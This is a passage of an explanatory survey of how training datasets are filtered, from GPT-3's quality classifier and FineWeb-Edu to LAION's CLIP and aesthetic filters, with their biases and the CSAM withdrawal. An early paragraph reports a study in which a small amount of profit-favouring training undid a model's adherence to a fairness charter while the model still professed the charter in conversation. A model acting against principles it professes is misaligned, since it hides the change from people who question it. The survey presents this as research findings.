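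Adding the good examples lowered the average on seven tests of general ability by two to four points. Adding them throughout training cut scores by 11 points on two of those tests, one of school science and one of physical common sense. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of this may be chance. The model also made its choices in two-line written scenarios, and a model that picks the right option there may behave differently when it has real tools and a long task.

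Someone has to define good conduct before writing a million examples of it. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this method could also align a model with bad actors' values, and they leave open which values a model should have. Filtering raises a similar problem, because a developer who removes criticism of AI to improve a model's behaviour also makes the model less informed about a public debate in which the developer has an interest.

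Later training can also undo the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional shipping business, where an AI dispatcher had to follow a charter of fair rules even when breaking them was more profitable. After further training on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time when fairness and profit conflicted. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

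## From GPT-3 to FineWeb-Edu: classifiers that decide which text is good

A page can pass every harm filter and still be worthless for training, for instance because it consists of keywords meant for a search engine. Simple rules about length and repetition catch a lot of this text, and many builders use quality classifiers for the rest. The builders choose some examples of good text or write a marking scheme, and the resulting model scores billions of pages that no person will ever look at. Its scores are harder to examine than a blocklist, whose entries anyone can read and dispute.

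### GPT-3's filter

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe an influential early example, the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3, in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl's archives for 2016 to 2019. Filtering and deduplication reduced this to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens.

The GPT-3 researchers used Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText as examples of good text. WebText was an earlier OpenAI dataset of pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. A page qualified if a post linking to it had earned at least three points from other users' votes. The contrasting examples came from raw Common Crawl. Nobody had marked these pages as bad, and many of them must have been good, so the classifier learned to distinguish the chosen collections from the crawl as a whole.

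The classifier was a logistic regression. It counts the words on a page, multiplies each count by a weight learned from the examples, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score *s* between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Here *x*₁ is the count of one word, *w*₁ is its weight, and *b* is a constant. Word order doesn't matter, so "the drug cures the disease" and "the disease cures the drug" get the same score.

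A simple threshold would have discarded every page below some score. OpenAI left the matter partly to chance. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − *s*. In the software OpenAI used, a draw with shape α exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*)<sup>−α</sup>. OpenAI set α to 9, which gives

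$$P(\text{keep}) = \big(1 + (1 - s)\big)^{-9} = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) applied the same rule to the web text in *The Pile*, an open dataset, using their own classifier and an α of 3.

| Score | Chance of keeping, α = 9 | Chance of keeping, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 13% |

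Even a page that scores 0 has some chance of being kept. Suppose 950,000 of a million pages score 0.1 and the other 50,000 score 0.9. With α at 9, the rule keeps about 2,900 of the low-scoring pages and 21,200 of the high-scoring ones, so the low-scoring pages fall from 95% of the collection to 12%.

Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring documents, plus some that were unlike their examples. They set α so that the scores of the text they kept would be distributed like those of WebText, which was collected from links on Reddit, and they found that the reweighting helped the model predict a range of other text. *The Pile* instead chose α to get the amount of text it needed. Its setting kept 24% of its crawl data, whereas an α of 9 would have kept 6%. A page scoring 0.5 was eleven times as likely to be kept in *The Pile* as in GPT-3's training data.

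OpenAI favored the reference collections again when it mixed the sources. Filtered Common Crawl made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of GPT-3's training text, while an enlarged WebText made up 4% of the tokens and 22% of the training text. On average, a passage from the enlarged WebText appeared 2.9 times in training, and one from the filtered crawl appeared 0.44 times.

### A test on school newspapers

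Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, investigated whose writing this filter prefers. They had reason to suspect bias because the people behind the reference collections are an unusual group. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest contributors were British and American news organisations.

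OpenAI had not released its classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues built a replica from the published description. The replica distinguished the reference collections from Common Crawl with 91.7% accuracy on text it had not seen. To get writing of a single kind by people in varied circumstances, they collected 910,000 articles from the newspaper websites of 1,410 US high schools. They matched the schools to census and education statistics, then ran a regression on 968 of them to estimate how a school's average classifier score changes with each feature when the other features stay the same.

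| Difference between two otherwise similar schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County wholly rural instead of wholly urban | −0.069 |
| Every adult in the ZIP code has a degree, instead of none | +0.059 |
| Public instead of private | +0.015 |
| Median home value twice as high | +0.010 |
| Twice as many students | +0.006 |

The regression predicts a score of roughly 0.30 for articles from a city public school with 1,000 students in an area of middling wealth, and roughly 0.23 for articles from a wholly rural school that is otherwise the same. Under OpenAI's rule, an article from the city school would have a 0.84% chance of being kept, and one from the rural school a 0.59% chance, which is about 30% lower.

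The differences also add up. The regression predicts a score about 0.11 higher for a school in a city where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000 than for one in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. If the city school's average score is 0.35, the rule is 1.8 times as likely to keep an article with that score as one with the rural school's average.

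These conversions are rough. The rule applies to individual articles, and one that scores 0.9 is 50 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.3, so a school's share of the dataset depends more on how many of its articles score very high than on its average score. Gururangan and colleagues call the individual effects "relatively modest", and all the features together explain only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores (an R² of 0.14). All the schools used one company's website template, so they were not a random sample. The census figures describe the neighbourhood, not the students who wrote the articles.

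The regression of schools' scores also does not control for topic, which strongly affects the classifier's scores. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 0.25 higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 0.05. Part of the rural gap may therefore arise because city students write more about national politics, rather than because of how rural students write. Filtering would make rural articles scarcer in either case. A dataset builder could correct for topic by sampling more pages on neglected subjects, but this would do little to correct for a style unfamiliar to the classifier.

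The study also compared the scores with other standards of good writing. It scored 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two groups. With that many articles, a gap of little more than two percentage points anywhere in the distribution would have been significant, so this is fairly strong evidence that the filter does not favour accurate outlets.

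The filter's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with examiners' grades on 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign learners. The essay question was far more closely related to the score than the grade was. By the regression's estimates, a middling essay would score about 0.74 if it discussed whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and about 0.04 if it discussed whether to travel in a group. OpenAI's rule would be about fifty times as likely to keep the essay on advertising. The filter also scored prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

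The filter was built to separate readable prose from the menus and spam in a crawl, not to check facts or mark exams. The study hardly tests that ability, since nearly everything in a school newspaper is readable. This is a fair defence of the filter, but it would be stronger if the filter were lenient. With α at 9, the rule discards 97% of pages that score 0.5, so it also selects among kinds of readable prose. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, and ask builders to say which text they favour and why.

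### A marking scheme in place of examples

FineWeb-Edu's makers did write down what kind of text they wanted. FineWeb is Hugging Face's English dataset of 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that a classifier rated as educational. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains how they made both.

Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to award each of 460,000 FineWeb pages up to five points. A page earns its third point if it is "appropriate for educational use and introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". It must be "devoid of any non-educational or complex content" to earn the fifth. The researchers referred to primary and grade school in the instructions because they did not want Llama 3 to favour very technical pages, such as research paper abstracts. Under these criteria, a good essay on contract law should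 score lower because it is too difficult.

Running Llama 3 on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small model to predict its scores. An existing program turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression calculates the predicted score from those numbers. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the pages Llama 3 had scored and tested it on the other 50,000. They then rounded the predicted scores to whole numbers and kept every page with at least 3. This left about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of FineWeb.

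At that threshold, the small model's F1 score was 82%. F1 combines the share of the model's selections that are correct with the share of all qualifying pages that it selects. Penedo and colleagues treated Llama 3's scores as the truth, so the figure measures how closely the small model reproduces those scores, including any bias in them.

As its criteria suggest, the filter increased the share of text about education and history and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how well models trained on each dataset predict other kinds of text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next token is on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

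| Text to predict | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Scientific papers | 32 | 23 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit posts | 24 | 30 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 99 | 192 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

As expected of a model trained on educational text, the FineWeb-Edu model predicted tweets from both groups less well than the FineWeb model did, but the decline was greater for African American English. Perplexity on African American English was 2.5 times that on white-aligned English for the FineWeb model and 3.0 times for the FineWeb-Edu model. None of the criteria in the marking scheme mentions dialect, so a builder who read only the scheme might not have predicted this.

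### Pages rewritten to sound like Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether the classifier responds to a page's content or its style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

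| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Newly admitted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's scores | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's scores | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7% in the paper's abstract and 6% in its main text. Both are large compared with the 9% of tokens that the filter already keeps, though pages and tokens are not quite comparable. The researchers found the rise in all 26 subject areas they tried. They warn that someone could use the same trick to get propaganda past the filter and into training data.

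Some of the rise may be deserved, because the marking scheme takes presentation into account. A page with disorganised writing earns only two points, and a fourth point requires a "clear and consistent writing style". A muddled page about photosynthesis becomes more useful to a pupil when someone tidies it up. The language model may also have added or changed facts despite its instructions, so Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that their figures are approximate. The experiment still shows that the same information can pass or fail depending on its style, and some writers are much more practised in encyclopedic English than others.

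Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked master's students to score 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu criteria, with three students scoring each page. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those from a newer version of Llama 3. This suggests that the large model already scores pages too high, before a small one is trained to copy it. But the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. The researchers picked pages whose scores had changed the most after rewriting, and they spread the sample evenly across the large model's scores. High scores are rare, so the sample contains far more of them than a random one would, and these are the scores most likely to be inflated.

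### One score and many languages

Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, criticise the idea of a single score. A legal analysis may contain careful reasoning and still score badly on educational value, while a page that teaches something may also be out of date or trying to sell a product. They instead offer a small language model that labels each document on 18 properties, including reasoning, commercial bias and the audience's level, so that builders can combine the labels themselves. This is close to the practice that Jeffrey's argument about vaccine batches suggested. However, the labels came from other language models, and Idahl and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with one of Google's models.

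They also point out that FineWeb-Edu and two other leading filtered datasets contain only English. Even simple rules often fail in other languages. A rule that requires full stops is useless for a language that doesn't end sentences with punctuation, and a rule about word length only works if there are spaces between words. Some researchers have trained separate classifiers for other languages, and propella-1 can label text in 57. But the three billion documents that Idahl and colleagues have labelled and released are in English and 14 other European languages.

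A strict filter is also less practical in a small language. Keeping 9% of FineWeb leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, enough to train a large model, but keeping 9% of a language with only a billion tokens on the web leaves 90 million. Dataset builders then have to accept lower-scoring pages or use the same few pages repeatedly, so the standard for training text will be different in English and in Icelandic.

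### What better benchmark results show

The main defence of quality classifiers is that they select text that trains better models. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to compare ways of building FineWeb. Within each comparison, the models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens. They usually trained two models on each version of the dataset to reduce the effect of chance.

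This method can reveal mistakes that people relying on their own sense of good data would miss. Penedo and colleagues had expected that removing duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl archives would help, but it barely did. In one archive from 2013, the 10% of text they kept was worse for training than the 90% they removed, because it contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. They changed the procedure as a result.

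FineWeb-Edu also did well on this kind of test. For models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, it raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It also saved computing power, because a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while training on the next-best open dataset took 300 billion to reach that score. This saving could determine whether a university group with a limited budget can train a useful model.

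But a filter that selects pages suited to a school curriculum will naturally help with school science questions. The same model predicts Reddit posts and entertainment articles less well, and neither MMLU nor ARC tests for that. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as the best compromise between these exams and other tests, like choosing the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday event. They had picked their eight benchmarks largely because small models give steady results on them. That is a sensible way to run experiments, but it means "quality" in FineWeb-Edu partly reflects what a small model can reliably show on a multiple-choice test.

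*GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the measured benefit of filtering can depend on the choice of tests. The IBM team combined several filters with looser settings and kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. They set separate readability limits for subjects such as science and medicine, where good pages tend to be harder to read. Their models beat those trained on FineWeb by 2.73 points on 11 common benchmarks, but by 1.75 points on an extended set of 20. If every benchmark counts equally, the gain on the nine additional ones was only about 0.6 points.

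Stricter filtering can also make a model worse. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) applied GPT-3's rule with values of α from 1 to 8 and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each result. Aggressive filtering hurt performance on a range of tasks, and a shortage of text was not the cause, because every training set was 40 gigabytes. Gao suspected Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Text that resembles the links popular on Reddit tends to be better up to a point, but beyond it a stricter filter mostly selects for the resemblance.

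### When the unfiltered text won

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether filtering is necessary. The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods built from human knowledge eventually lose to simpler ones that use more computing power.

They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter only required some common English words and kept 50% of the text. A filter for English kept 28%. The strictest followed the recipe of DCLM-Baseline, a leading open dataset that uses a quality classifier, and kept 2.1%. They then trained models of various sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times, and compared the best result from each version.

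For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave better results than the raw text however long training lasted. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text gave better results than all five after enough training. Mohri and colleagues measured success mainly by how well a model predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic textbooks and stories. The larger models trained on raw text therefore became better at predicting the kind of text that the filters are meant to select. All three test sets were in English, yet even removing other languages eventually gave worse results than keeping them.

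When Mohri and colleagues deliberately added documents made of random letters, larger models were also harmed less. Adding real documents with their words shuffled eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". They attribute these results to large models having room to learn junk and good prose separately, while a small model has to compromise between them. This fits the earlier point that a skewed mix of inputs does little harm to a flexible enough model. However, they expect that a model trained often enough on the false claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it as fact. In a brief check of four exam subjects, they found that pages supporting the correct answer far outnumbered pages contradicting it.

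The results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, which a large model soon exhausts, and raw text needs far more computing power before it gives better results than filtered text. For Common Crawl as a whole, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text will outperform one standard set of simple filters at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The prediction also extrapolates a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive of 240 trillion. They did not study the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and their text came from before 2023, when the web held little AI writing.

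They also cite Saada and colleagues (2025), who found that a quality classifier can improve benchmark scores without making a model any better at predicting the "high-quality" text it was supposed to imitate. Together with the IBM and Gao results, this suggests that a classifier's score is better evidence of how useful a page will be for a model of a certain size, with a limited budget, evaluated on certain tests, than of how good the page is in general.

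If the prediction holds, large developers will eventually have less reason to discard rural newspapers or tweets in dialect for the sake of performance. Their datasets will still depend on which pages the crawler collected, since even the "unfiltered" text in these experiments is a sample of Common Crawl.

### Guessing which dataset an example came from

All the studies so far test for a particular preference, such as one for city schools or Wikipedia's style. A more general test is whether a classifier can identify which dataset an example came from. If two datasets were both fair samples of the same population, no classifier could do better than chance. So when a classifier succeeds, at most one of the datasets can be a fair sample of that population.

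Torralba and Efros (2011) invented the test for pictures in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* and called it "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets that researchers used to train programs to recognise objects. A simple classifier named the right dataset 39% of the time, when guessing would have given 8%. Part of the task was easy, because some datasets tended to contain landscapes and others single objects. But the classifier also named the right dataset for 61% of pictures cropped to show only a car, when guessing among the five datasets used would have given 20%. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another tended to include racing cars.

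Because of these differences, programs that learned to find pictures of cars in one dataset had an average precision of 53% on new pictures from the same dataset but 28% on pictures from the others. Torralba and Efros noticed that researchers had built each new dataset to avoid the faults of earlier ones but had ended up with similar faults in a new form. They also recognized that their test was limited, because measuring a dataset's bias properly would require comparing it with the visual world, and that comparison would itself need a dataset.

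Thirteen years later, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with three much larger and more varied collections. A modern neural network identified which collection a picture came from 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing, so size and variety had not made the collections interchangeable. Accuracy was higher than in the original experiment, but this does not show that datasets have become more biased, because the classifier was far better and had fewer collections to choose from. In a follow-up, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) traced some of the differences to how people had gathered the pictures. One collection came entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr and had many outdoor scenes and people. Another had the fewest kinds of object per picture, possibly because its makers had selected images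 that resembled those in an older dataset.

Those collections had different sources, so some difference was to be expected. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, largely ruled out that explanation by using text datasets that all come from Common Crawl. They trained a small language model to tell passages from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb apart. The makers of these three used similar simple rules and no quality classifier, yet the model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, it was right 94% of the time. When the task was to separate only C4 from FineWeb, the model was right 88% of the time, and two machine learning researchers judging by eye were right 63% of the time.

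Many of the cues the model used are trivial. The program that extracted DCLM-Baseline's text often puts a blank line between sentences, which immediately identifies the dataset. When Mansour and Heckel stripped the layout from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. When they had another model rewrite the passages and avoid unnecessary formatting, accuracy fell to 66%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. Dates may explain part of the remainder, since C4 comes from a single month in 2019 and FineWeb from archives spanning 2013 to 2024. Mansour and Heckel first called these differences "bias" but later called them "fingerprints", so that readers would not take them for prejudice about race or gender.

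Language models reproduce the distinctive features of their training datasets, so a classifier trained only on the original datasets could also tell which one a model had trained on from the text the model wrote. These features affect performance as well. Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on each of seven datasets and another on an equal mixture, using the same number of tokens each time. Every model was best at predicting text from its own dataset. On a varied outside test that included tweets, computer code and academic writing, the FineWeb-Edu model had the worst perplexity (66) and the mixture model had the best (41). Mixing datasets is therefore a simple way to offset the peculiarities of any one team's filters.

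## LAION and other image collections: pictures chosen by another model

Most open collections of captioned pictures also start from Common Crawl. A web page can pair a good picture with a useless caption, so the builders have to judge the two together. The best-known collections come from LAION, a nonprofit founded in 2021 by the German high-school teacher Christoph Schuhmann. LAION used CLIP, an existing OpenAI model, to judge the pairs, so its datasets contain mainly pictures that CLIP could already match to their captions.

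### How CLIP filtering works

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they collected 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and captions. They searched Common Crawl for the addresses of pictures with alt-text, the text a page supplies for screen readers and for browsers that cannot show the picture. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had uninformative text, such as the word "blank". Some site owners fill alt-text with keywords for search engines.

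CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pairs so that the lists for a picture and its own caption would point in similar directions, and the lists for mismatched pairs would not. If *x* is the picture's list and *y* the caption's, their cosine similarity is

$$\text{similarity}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

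The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their directions matter. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real pictures and captions score much lower than 0.96 even when they match well. LAION kept pairs that scored at least 0.3 for LAION-400M, its first large dataset. For LAION-5B, it lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest, which it scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. This still removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs.

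Suppose a blogger in Accra posts a photograph of kenkey, a Ghanaian dish of fermented maize dough wrapped in husks, with the caption "kenkey and fried fish". CLIP was trained on few pictures of kenkey and many of tamales, which look similar, so its list for the photograph points towards tamales, while its list for the caption points mostly towards fish. The pair scores 0.24 and LAION drops it. Another site wrongly captions the same photograph "tamales on a plate", and that pair scores 0.31 and stays. A model trained on the result will learn that kenkey is a tamale. The scores are invented, but the problem follows from the method. The filter scores the picture and caption together, so it selects on both *x* and *y* in the earlier formula for skewed samples, and collecting more pairs in the same way will not correct the error.

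OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, so nobody outside the company can check them. In CLIP's documentation, OpenAI also described any use in a deployed product as out of scope. Schuhmann and colleagues replied that all datasets of this size were then private, which left research on models like CLIP to a few companies. They reported that models trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to OpenAI's, and they strongly recommended that people use LAION-5B only for academic research. Stability AI nevertheless used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

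LAION also published each pair's similarity score and tagged offensive pictures instead of removing them, so users could apply stricter standards. The release left out the 44 billion rejected pairs, so users could not loosen the standards LAION had applied.

### Whose pictures the filter removes

To measure what CLIP filtering removes, Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a collection the DataComp project had gathered from Common Crawl. Like DataComp, they kept the highest-scoring 30% of pairs. They then compared groups by pass rate, the share of a group's pairs that the filter keeps.

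English captions made up 35.5% of the collection, and 48% of them passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, so about 20% of captions in other languages passed, and English rose to about 57% of what remained. A French caption can describe its picture accurately and still fail, because CLIP was trained on English. This result does not apply directly to LAION-5B, which used the multilingual model for its other languages. But Hong and colleagues also found lower pass rates for websites from non-Western countries, and some of that gap persisted when they looked only at English captions.

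Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and examined the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more faces labelled male than female. Afterwards there were 63.9% more, so the female share fell from 41% to 38%. But girls and young women passed the filter more often than boys and young men, while among people in their sixties, men passed more often. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of groups that are already scarce.

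Their results on race do not fit the pattern well. A second method grouped pictures by comparing each face with a database of people who had stated their race. Pictures grouped as white made up two thirds of the total but passed less often than those grouped as Black or Latino. Pictures grouped as Asian passed least often. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" had low pass rates. Those mentioning women passed 61% of the time, twice the average, so a group can have a high pass rate when identified by captions and a low one when identified by faces.

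The software's guesses about sex and age are sometimes wrong, and Hong and colleagues do not claim that CLIP rejects pictures because of who is in them. Some groups may simply appear more often on websites with careful captions. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. They sell pictures by describing them plainly, and many of their pictures show young adults. If that explains part of the gap between younger and older women, the loss of older women is partly a side effect of a filter that passes more pictures with commercial-style captions, though the dataset has fewer older women whatever the cause.

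### Hateful captions at two sizes

A caption can match its picture and still be offensive. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane (2021) found pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, soon after its release, that had passed the CLIP filter. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a larger dataset was any better. They drew 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and used a program to estimate how likely each was to be hateful, targeted at a group or aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

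About three captions in a thousand failed, and the rate was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. With so many captions, chance can't explain the difference. At that rate, the English part of LAION-5B holds around 7 million captions that would fail. Some are open to dispute. One of the paper's examples of text scoring 0.9 for hate is a headline about government spending on illegal immigrants.

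Birhane and colleagues treat the increase as an effect of scale, but a larger sample drawn in the same way would have the same rate, so something about the selection must have changed. They suggest that LAION had moved on to worse parts of Common Crawl or had lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. Either would mean that LAION accepted different kinds of pairs in order to get more of them. The comparison is evidence against the idea that making a dataset larger makes it cleaner, but it does not show that size alone makes a dataset more hateful.

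### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

When a dataset has billions of entries, even very rare filter failures matter. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly used software that reduces an image to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with hashes of known abuse images held by child-protection organisations. They did not look at the pictures themselves. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

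Thiel counted 1,008 links, about one in 5.8 million. LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, telling Fortune (2023) that it had acted "in an abundance of caution". LAION pointed out in its first response that it distributed links, not pictures, and that it had filtered for illegal content before release. Thiel told Fortune that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market".

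LAION (2024) describes the repaired dataset, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations gave LAION 16.2 million hashes, and it removed 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. Many of the other links probably no longer worked. Hashes can only identify images that somebody has already reported, so LAION also used its own classifier for sexual content. Nearly all of the known matches had scored above 0.95, and in one version of the dataset LAION removed every pair above that score whose caption contained suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million pairs, or some 29,000 for every known link. A second version used a threshold of 0.45 and removed 176 million, though few people would object to losing that many pairs to exclude images of child sexual abuse.

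LAION complains that it learned of the report from a journalist the day before publication, and says an earlier warning would have let it remove the links sooner. It also argues that openness made the discovery possible, because outsiders can't examine datasets that companies keep secret. This is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect a dataset, but a weaker defence of unrestricted release because, as the Stanford researchers note, no central authority can clean or recall the copies of an open dataset. LAION now asks users for their affiliation before giving them access.

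### Whose taste LAION-Aesthetics records

People usually want an image generator to produce attractive pictures, and CLIP's similarity score does not measure attractiveness. A sharp photograph of a car park with the caption "car park" may score very well. LAION therefore trained a second model to predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" According to LAION's announcement, the first version was trained on 5,000 rated images, all generated by AI. LAION then applied it to the web pictures in LAION-5B and offers the 120 million that scored above 7 on its project page.

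*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the ratings behind the later version, which researchers still use widely.

| Collection | Pictures | Who rated them | Median ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 competition photographs | Members of a photography website | 201 |
| SAC | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
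| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from LAION-5B | 18 LAION volunteers | 1 |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in SAC. According to its documentation, the raters probably live mostly in the United States and Europe and lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. The photography website was in English, and its members voted on how well each picture suited a competition's theme, so their scores measure something different from the volunteers' ratings. Schuhmann combined the three collections, chose the type of model by looking at its results, and said in a video that the mixture suited his "subjective taste".

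The predictor, trained on average ratings, turns CLIP's list of numbers for a picture into one score. Averaging hides disagreement, because a strange photograph that half the voters rate 9 and half rate 1 gets the same average as a dull one that everybody rates 5. AVA's makers had kept the full spread of votes for this reason, and found that the most divisive pictures tended to be unconventional.

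LAION used this version to select about 1.2 billion pictures with English captions and scores of at least 4.5, and 625,000 with scores of at least 6.5. Taylor and colleagues ran the same predictor on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt to see which ones would score higher.

| Artist | Works | Scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 |
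| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted realistic street scenes. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the whole collection but 73% of the works scoring at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5. Nearly all of these were paintings, prints or photographs by Western or Japanese artists, and none were African, Islamic or Egyptian art. Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in this, but much of it may have a simpler explanation. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects, wherever the objects come from. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score, 4.29, below Islamic art at 4.56. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median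 of 4.72, almost the same as the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas at 4.71. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's preference for flat, figurative pictures may account for part of the gap. That preference still disadvantages cultures whose best-known art is carved or woven.

In LAION-Aesthetics, words for women appeared more often, and words for men less often, in the captions of the top-scoring pictures than in the captions of the rest. The CLIP filter had the opposite effect on faces. Taylor and colleagues do not count the result as a gain for women, because they link it to a long tradition of painting women for men to look at. The same subset draws heavily on sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, so those whose pictures score well are mainly supplying training data to a competitor.

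The audit gives stronger evidence of which images the predictor scores highly than of why. The raters' tastes are a plausible cause, but nobody has trained the same model on ratings from people elsewhere, such as in Lagos, and compared the results. Schuhmann called the work ongoing and asked for volunteers to improve it. LAION's project page invited people to filter the full dataset by their own criteria. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

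### From the dataset to the model

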